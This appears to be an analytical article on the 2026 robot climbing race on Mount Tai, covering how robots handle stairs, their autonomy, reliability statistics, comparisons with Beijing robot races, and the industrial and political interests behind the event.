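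A track lies across several step edges at once, so the staircase acts as a ramp. On steps 19 cm high and 30 cm deep, the edges are about 36 cm apart along the slope. A track with at least 71 cm in contact always touches two of them, while a shorter one sometimes rests on a single edge and rocks. The front of the track also has to be high enough to get onto the first step, so many tracked robots have a sloping front or arms that swing forward. At the top, the robot tips over the last edge and can land hard.

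The irregular steps on Mount Tai make this harder. A stone that sticks out above the line of the other steps can lift the track off the steps next to it and leave the robot balancing on one edge. Steepness is a problem too. The example staircase slopes at 32°, but several steps in a row that were 19 cm high and only 13 cm deep would slope at 56°. Friction alone could not hold a rubber track on that slope, so the track's ridges would have to hook over the step edges, which foot traffic has rounded.

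人民網日本語版 describes all-terrain robots that switch between wheels and tracks. Wheels would suit the gentle first part of the course and tracks would suit the steeper flights of steps, though carrying both adds weight. The article suggests using them to scout mountain routes and to go ahead of rescuers in an emergency, when getting through matters more than speed.

Spherical robots are the least suited to stairs. They usually roll by moving a weight inside the shell, and to climb a step, the robot's centre of mass has to move forward past the edge. If the weight can shift the centre of mass by 30% of the radius, a ball 60 cm across can climb a step of only 1.4 cm without a run-up. The same design would have to be more than 8 m across to roll up a 19 cm step. Any spherical robot that climbed the stairs of Mount Tai must therefore have jumped, used extra limbs or had help.

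## Whether the race shows that robots are ready for outdoor work

CMG presented the race as a step out of the laboratory. In its July launch notice, CCTV News (央视新闻) said the uneven ground would test how well robots perceive, decide, act and keep working. By October, the organisers said they aimed to bring robots closer to real-world use. Zhang Weilan went further in Global Times on race day, writing that the competition showed robots moving beyond laboratory demonstrations into rescue, inspection and delivery.

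The robots obviously left the laboratory, and there are good reasons to think that Mount Tai is a useful place to test them. It is much less certain that a robot that climbs the mountain can also do a job outdoors, and that claim needs different evidence.

### The case for testing on a mountain

Zhang Guoteng, the Shandong University professor, told CCTV News that a laboratory can have steps and slopes but can hardly reproduce such a long, unbroken series of them. He mentioned the broken foot screws and said that batteries drained much faster than expected because of the terrain and the temperature. His team also recorded joint torques, body posture and energy use, and he considered such data and experience more important for research than the race result.

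Engineers can use recordings like these to improve a simulation. They can replay the recorded joint commands on a simulated robot and adjust the simulated motors and ground until the simulated torques match the recorded ones.

The screws show another benefit of a long course. A robot would have to climb a ten-step laboratory staircase 210 times to match the number of steps between Hongmen and Hutian Pavilion. A test rig could load a foot once a second and reach 100,000 loads in 28 hours, but engineers first have to know which loads to apply, and they can measure those during a real climb.

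Xiang Ligang, president of the Beijing Institute of Intelligent Era Industry, told Zhang Weilan that competition quickly exposes weaknesses and lets teams adapt useful ideas from their rivals. He also compared robot contests to early car and aircraft exhibitions, which attracted public attention and investment. Teams can easily copy what they see from the path, such as a lower camera or a better way to carry cargo, but not the software, about which the teams disclosed little. Xiang called the mountain a "reality check" as well as a milestone because it exposed weaknesses in balance, perception and decision-making.

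The companies told Xinhua they took part because the race turned general abilities into a specific task with results that could be compared. UNIUBI's Wang Yingtong said the company hoped to gather data and experience for disaster relief and for inspecting power facilities and industrial parks. Chen Xiyun of Unitree said conditions including rain and crowds of tourists made Mount Tai an ideal testing ground, according to Xinhua's English-language report.

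Liu Wenqiang, a vice-president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry, was more careful. He told Xinhua that the important thing is to turn the technology from the race into products that are safe, reliable, affordable and practical. A robot's finishing time is very weak evidence of any of these qualities.

### How much the robots did by themselves

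GENISOM's marketing manager, Li Jinxiang, told Xinhua that robots must gradually learn to work without close human control to play a large part in transport, inspection and disaster relief. He said this would take much more data and training. Xinhua's reporters saw that many humanoids on the mountain still depended on their operators.

The known claims of full autonomy are all for robot dogs (the A2, the D50 and Cyvet) and probably come from the companies. Nobody seems to have claimed full autonomy for the NE01, the winning humanoid, and the organisers have not published a list of how each team controlled its robot. The rules rewarded autonomy, at least in the four-legged speed race, but it is not known by how much.

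东木褚 wrote on Huxiu that several teams mapped the route with lidar and cameras before the race. A robot with such a map has to work out where it is, follow a known path and avoid obstacles. An inspection robot that walks the same round every day does a similar job. Disaster relief is much less similar, because a landslide may have destroyed the path on the map.

The course also had better communications and power supply than most outdoor workplaces. 东木褚 lists nearly 10 km of optical cable, 11 hubs for wireless access points, four wireless base stations and a 500-kilowatt generator truck. Much of this may have served the television broadcast, and it is unclear whether any robot needed the network. If some did, they would have trouble in places without one, such as a remote valley or an area hit by an earthquake.

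Zhang Weimin, the robotics professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Science and Technology Daily that some robots could move forward only when their operators pulled them. He distinguished between a robot that reaches the finish because somebody is always holding it and one that completes a task alone and returns safely. He said a working robot should decide for itself whether to slow down, change its gait or take another route when it slips, misses a step, finds its way blocked or has a joint get hot.

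Some human control would still be acceptable in a working robot, but much depends on how many robots one person can look after. In the haulage example for the load-carrying race, having an operator walk with each robot raised the cost from 3.4 to 5.6 yuan per kilogram. If one operator could look after ten robots, the cost would be about 3.6 yuan per kilogram.

Suppose each of those ten robots needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. At least two would then need help at once about 9% of the time:

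1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.09

A robot that had to wait would need to be able to stop safely on a staircase full of visitors. An employer planning a robot service would also need to know how often people intervened during the race and for how long, but the published results from Mount Tai include neither figure.

### What the Beijing half-marathons add

Beijing's half-marathon for humanoids has clearer rules on autonomy. Tiangong Ultra won the first race, in April 2025, in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds against a field of 20 teams, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). A year later, more than 100 teams took part, and a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The winner's average speed rose from 7.9 to 25.1 km/h.

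In 2026 the organisers ranked all the robots together but multiplied the times of remote-controlled ones by 1.2, as Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded rule violations, battery changes and penalties. Radio chips and pressure mats recorded the times.

The weighting changed the winner. A remotely controlled Honor robot was the fastest, but an autonomous one won the title, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). The last column of the table shows the published times with the 1.2 rule applied.

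| Honor robot | Control | Actual time | Weighted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | autonomous | 50:26 | 50:26 |
| Second place | autonomous | about 51 minutes | about 51 minutes |
| Third place | autonomous | about 53 minutes | about 53 minutes |
| First across the line | remote control | 48:19 | 57:59 |

The names of the two fastest robots are easy to confuse. *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026) calls the remotely controlled one Lightning and the winner Shandian, which is Chinese for "lightning".

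The autonomous winner took only 4.4% longer than the remotely controlled robot, so any coefficient above about 1.044 would have put it ahead. Autonomy apparently slowed Honor's robot only slightly on a road with barriers keeping human runners away. Most other teams were not at that level. Only about 40% of the robots ran autonomously, even though the rules penalized remote control by 20%. The other teams presumably could not navigate the course autonomously, or expected autonomy to slow them by more than that.

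If the same rule had applied on Mount Tai, a remotely controlled robot dog would have had to finish in under 36 minutes 24 seconds to beat the A2's official time of 43 minutes 41 seconds. An operator following on foot would have needed to be a good mountain runner to keep up.

The half-marathon provides much less evidence of how well robots move on rough ground. The NE01, the fastest humanoid on Mount Tai, averaged 3.5 km/h on the easiest part of the mountain, about a seventh of the half-marathon winner's speed. They were different robots, but the gap is far too large for a road time to be a useful predictor of performance on a climb.

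Some commentators drew a stronger conclusion from the Beijing half-marathon. *Embodied AI makes quantum leap in China* (Cheng, 2026) quotes one of them, Yan, who said that completing the race means robots have "the baseline capability to enter industrial environments". Yan argued that a stage show can succeed after many rehearsals, while a long race tests batteries, joint temperatures and balance under changing conditions.

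The race is reasonable evidence of endurance. Running for 50 minutes without overheating is an achievement, and Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi said the liquid cooling could later be useful in industry. But running doesn't test whether a robot can pick something up, open a door or notice a leaking pipe. Each robot also ran the race only once, and the rules allowed battery changes.

The failures on Mount Tai may not be permanent, because robots are improving quickly. The winning time in the robot half-marathon fell by more than two-thirds in one year. Reliability may be improving just as quickly, but the race organisers do not publish comparable figures for it.

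### How many climbs would show reliability

A robot that climbs Mount Tai once has shown that it can finish, but not how often it would fail. Let p be the probability that it fails on any one climb. If the climbs are independent, the probability of n climbs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a buyer wants to be 95% confident that the robot fails on fewer than 5% of climbs. The test has to be long enough that a robot with a failure rate of exactly 5% would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

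0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The robot therefore needs 59 faultless climbs in a row. A robot with a 95% chance of success on each climb would have a 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485 chance of passing by luck, or just under 5%. With 58 climbs, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly above the 5% limit.

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of climbs.

| Faultless climbs | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
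|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 20 | above 14% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |

One successful climb is weak evidence that a robot is reliable, because even a robot that fails 19 times out of 20 has a 5% chance of succeeding on any given climb. If a robot fails once during testing, it needs 93 climbs to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%.

A 5% failure rate would also be rather high for a working robot. A robot making two climbs a day would fail every ten days on average, and somebody would have to fetch it from the stairs. Even a 1% rate would be far too high for failures that could hurt someone, such as a 60 kg robot falling onto visitors. At that rate, ten robots making two climbs a day would have such an accident about every five days.

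The city's overall finishing rate of 86.5% does not show that robots are ready for outdoor work. If it means that 77 of 89 teams finished, and the teams were a random sample of similar robots, the true failure rate would probably be between 8% and 22%. Even these generous assumptions do not support a failure rate below 5%, and robots climbing the full course without help probably failed more often.

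At a failure rate of 13.5%, a robot would have only a 23% chance of completing ten climbs in a row.

The definition of a failure also matters. GENISOM's robot dog was the first to finish with cargo, but it restarted twice because of overheating. It succeeded if the test only requires the goods to arrive. It failed if the test requires the robot to keep working without stopping. An expert who spoke anonymously to Science and Technology Daily suggested measuring four things:

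- how long a robot works continuously
- how many tasks it completes
- how often people intervene
- whether it can recover by itself after an accident

CMG had already tested recovery from falls in May 2025, when it staged fights between Unitree G1 humanoids in Hangzhou. One of the main scoring criteria was whether a robot could stand up within eight seconds of falling, according to TechNode's *Unitree G1 robots battle in world's first humanoid robot combat tournament* (2025). Human teams operated the robots, so the contest didn't test how well the robots made decisions. A robot that falls on a mountain path also has to stop sliding and then get up on a slope.

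A company could run the longer test quite easily, since 59 climbs at two a day take about a month. UNIUBI spent two weeks at the mountain before the race, so some teams may already have made dozens of climbs. If they published records of every climb, including the failures, buyers would learn much more than they can from the race results.

The climbs would also have to be independent in practice. Fifty-nine runs in dry weather are little evidence of how a robot would perform in rain, and as a screw wears, each climb becomes riskier than the one before. A useful test would include different weather and several robots of the same model, with only normal maintenance between runs.

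### Climbing is only part of a job

Zhang Guoteng and Wang Xiao, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Industrial Internet, told CCTV that the robots' mobility had met "basic requirements" but that this did not necessarily make them ready for real-world tasks, according to excerpts published by China Daily. They said the challenges of industrial work are not comparable to those of the climb.

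They saw the most urgent need for robots in dangerous jobs in mining, energy, metallurgy and chemicals, where employers struggle to find workers. Robots could start with simple tasks in these industries. They were more cautious about precision assembly and flexible material handling, which leave little room for error.

The two experts also gave four conditions that a robot has to meet in dangerous jobs. The race tested only some of them.

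| Condition | How far the race tested it |
|---|---|
| A body with safety functions, including protection against explosions and dust | No known test |
| Reliable accuracy, stability and force for the task | Stability on steps, usually in a single run |
| The intelligence to handle abnormal conditions by itself | Partly, but people helped many robots |
| A "safety baseline": beyond its limits, it shuts down, asks for help or allows remote control | No known test |

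A mine with flammable gas differs from Mount Tai because a spark from a motor or a damaged battery could cause an explosion. A robot for such a mine needs sealed or specially protected parts. These add weight and make the robot harder to cool, and cooling was already a problem on Mount Tai.

The overheated G1 illustrates the last condition. Its operator withdrew it, which was sensible on a mountain full of people. In a mine or a burning building, there may be nobody close enough to decide this, so the robot would have to detect the problem and stop somewhere safe or call for help. The condition allows remote control, so a robot can be useful without being autonomous all the time.

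Wang Peng, an associate researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Science and Technology Daily that the biggest bottleneck for humanoids is working continuously without human help, rather than the "brain". A robot with hot joints has to decide whether to slow down, change its gait or rest, and the decision depends on its motors, cooling and battery as well as its software. Li Jinxiang has a different emphasis, saying that the robots mainly need more data and better AI. Both views can be right, because a robot that chooses its path badly also wastes energy and heats its motors.

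Four-legged robots are closer to regular outdoor work than humanoids are. Zhang Guoteng told CCTV News that four-legged robots already have fairly mature uses in industrial inspection, while humanoids are still moving from research to application. He said humanoids are already used in education, research and entertainment, and are being tried in car factories and industrial logistics.

Examples from outside the race support his view of robot dogs. 郭方达 (2026) reports in *向“险处难处”走，国产工业机器人这样精准补位* that Chinese models patrolled the football stadium in Monterrey, Mexico, during the 2026 World Cup, climbing the steps and checking narrow passages. A company in Tianjin uses another robot dog to monitor the Haihe river. It walks to the bank, takes a water sample, returns and uploads the data. Liu Baoming, a co-founder of the company, said irregular outdoor settings demand a wider range of abilities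 than factories do.

These jobs, like the haulage already under way on Mount Tai, are better evidence of readiness for outdoor work than any race result because the robots have to do something useful, though the jobs are fairly narrow. The reports do not include how often the robots fail or how many people look after them, so it is hard to tell how much labour the robots save.

### Contests with more realistic tasks

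Some other competitions come closer to testing work. In autumn 2026, more than ten teams entered a contest in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district that tested how well four-legged robots could carry loads over difficult terrain and search for people in emergencies. Its 16 tasks included crossing obstacles with a load, recognising targets and searching rubble, according to People's Daily Online's *从赛场迈向生活 智能机器人加速融入现实场景* (2026). The rubble search results would be more useful to a fire brigade than a climbing time.

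The organisers had previously compared teams' proposals, and in 2026 they added tests on a real course. Meng Yang, who heads a robotics innovation centre in the district, said the site would become a public test platform after the contest.

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, had 2,056 robots from 666 teams, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World Humanoid Robot Games open in Beijing* (2026). The winning time over 1,500 metres fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 22 seconds in a year. Besides sport, the programme covered nine kinds of practical use, including housework, industrial work and emergency rescue (Beijing Municipal Government, *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*, 2026).

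In one event, robots had 30 minutes to unplug the connectors, charge three vehicles and put the connectors back. In another, many robots autonomously shredded paper, printed documents and arranged name plates. Unlike the climb at Mount Tai, these tasks need hands and a correct sequence of actions. But they took place indoors, on a speed-skating oval, so they did not test rain, mud or uneven ground.

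A test for outdoor work would combine climbing with other tasks. For example, a robot could climb to a pumping station, read a gauge, close a valve and come back down while referees counted every human intervention. The load-carrying race on Mount Tai came closest to this, but people almost certainly loaded and unloaded the cargo.

### The critics and their answers

The most hostile commentary followed the G1's withdrawal. In *频频翻车背后，宇树到底行不行？*, a column on the technology site DoNews, 李仁杰 (2026) mocked a machine that was supposed to take over hard labour but needed people to look after it. The column also lists earlier failures by Unitree's robots. One fell just before the finish of the Beijing half-marathon in April, and another lost a lower leg during a failed sideways flip at a conference in October.

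Unitree's defenders usually say that customers, not the company, programmed and entered most of the robots in these videos. 李仁杰 accepts this and notes that robots entered by Unitree itself have done well, but argues in the column that the public sees a Unitree-branded robot on a stretcher and doesn't care who programmed it.

That answer is about reputation, but the defence is also weak on outdoor work, because if a robot climbs well only when its maker's own engineers prepare it, it is not yet a product that a mine or a park can simply buy and use. A team led by one of Unitree's marketing managers won with the A2, so the result shows more about what the manufacturer can achieve than about what an ordinary customer could do with the same robot.

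Videos are also a poor guide to how often the robots fail, because people share the funniest moments and companies publish their best runs. The anonymous expert in Science and Technology Daily warned against looking only at the failures, since other robots did very well. People in the industry told Xinhua that a fall shows where balance software needs work and that human intervention shows the limit of a robot's autonomy. Engineers can draw these conclusions because they have the robot's data, which people who only see the video lack.

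In *“机器人登泰山”检验应用真功夫*, a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, 赖奇春 (2026) welcomed the race as a demanding test but warned local governments not to look only at whether a robot can complete a contest. 赖奇春 wrote that they should also ask whether it can run stably for a long time, solve a real problem and create enough value to justify its cost. The commentary names three obstacles to wider use: too few applications, a mismatch between what robots can do and what users need, and costs that are too high for the benefits.

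赖奇春 also said that not every mountain is suitable for such races, and that organisers need to separate the course from the public, assess the risks in advance and prepare for emergencies. The same advice applies to working robots, but a park can't close its main path to the public every day for deliveries.

### Who benefits from the claim

The race fitted a national campaign to train humanoids and other robots in real settings. China's industry ministry and the agency that supervises large state-owned companies launched the campaign in June 2026. It aims for more than 100 high-value applications by the end of the year, according to 郭方达. People's Daily Online describes the goal as moving robots from "performance mode" to "work mode".

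The launch notice from CCTV News presents the race as an example of the programme in action, and quotes the programme's call for data from real robots and for robots to be used regularly in production and daily life. The organisers therefore had a reason to describe the event as practical training as well as entertainment. National policy gave them another reason, since China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes robotics a strategic emerging industry and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) an industry of the future.

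Production figures show why the government wants more uses for robots. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had over 400 models, according to ministry data reported by Zhang Weilan. In all of 2025, Chinese manufacturers shipped 14,400 humanoids, 84.7% of the world total, Cheng reports. The figures come from different bodies, and the first counts production and the second shipments, but output has clearly grown very quickly.

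Chinese-developed robot dogs also account for nearly 70% of global sales, the ministry's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, said at a press conference reported in *机器人正逐渐替代高温 有毒 高空 高危等岗位* (王凤仪, 2026). Revenue at China's larger robotics companies reached 165.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 24.5% from a year earlier, according to 郭方达. That total covers many kinds of robots, including factory arms.

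None of these figures measures how well robots work outdoors. A robot counts as output whether it inspects a power line every day or dances at a shop opening. As production grows quickly, manufacturers also need more urgently to find buyers with regular work for their machines.

CMG is an unusual sports organiser because its president, Shen Haixiong, is also a vice minister in the Communist Party's Publicity Department. When CMG launched its first robot contest, for robot dogs, in February 2025, Shen called the robotics industry a key indicator of a nation's technological innovation and manufacturing ability, according to CGTN's *CMG launches robot dog athletics competition* (2025). CMG therefore has good reason to show progress, though it also broadcast the falls and the experts' doubts.

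Tai'an had more direct interests in the race. At its press conference afterward, the city described the event as a new calling card for Mount Tai, according to 闪电新闻. The city also published a list of more than 100 possible uses for robots, including preventing forest fires, maintaining mountain facilities and serving tourists. The list does not show that robots are already doing this work, and the signed investment projects have not yet produced factories or jobs. CCTV News stated the aim openly in a headline about turning the race's publicity into industrial growth.

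The city also promised to let registered teams that pass training at the foot of the mountain test on parts of it without paying entrance or site fees. This could produce better evidence, because the fees might otherwise keep smaller teams from making dozens of climbs. The offer also serves Tai'an's aim of becoming a centre for testing mountain robots.

Liu Wenqiang, Wang Xiao and the anonymous expert work for institutes under the ministry that runs the training programme, so they had little reason to play down the robots' success. Their caution therefore deserves more weight than the companies' confidence.
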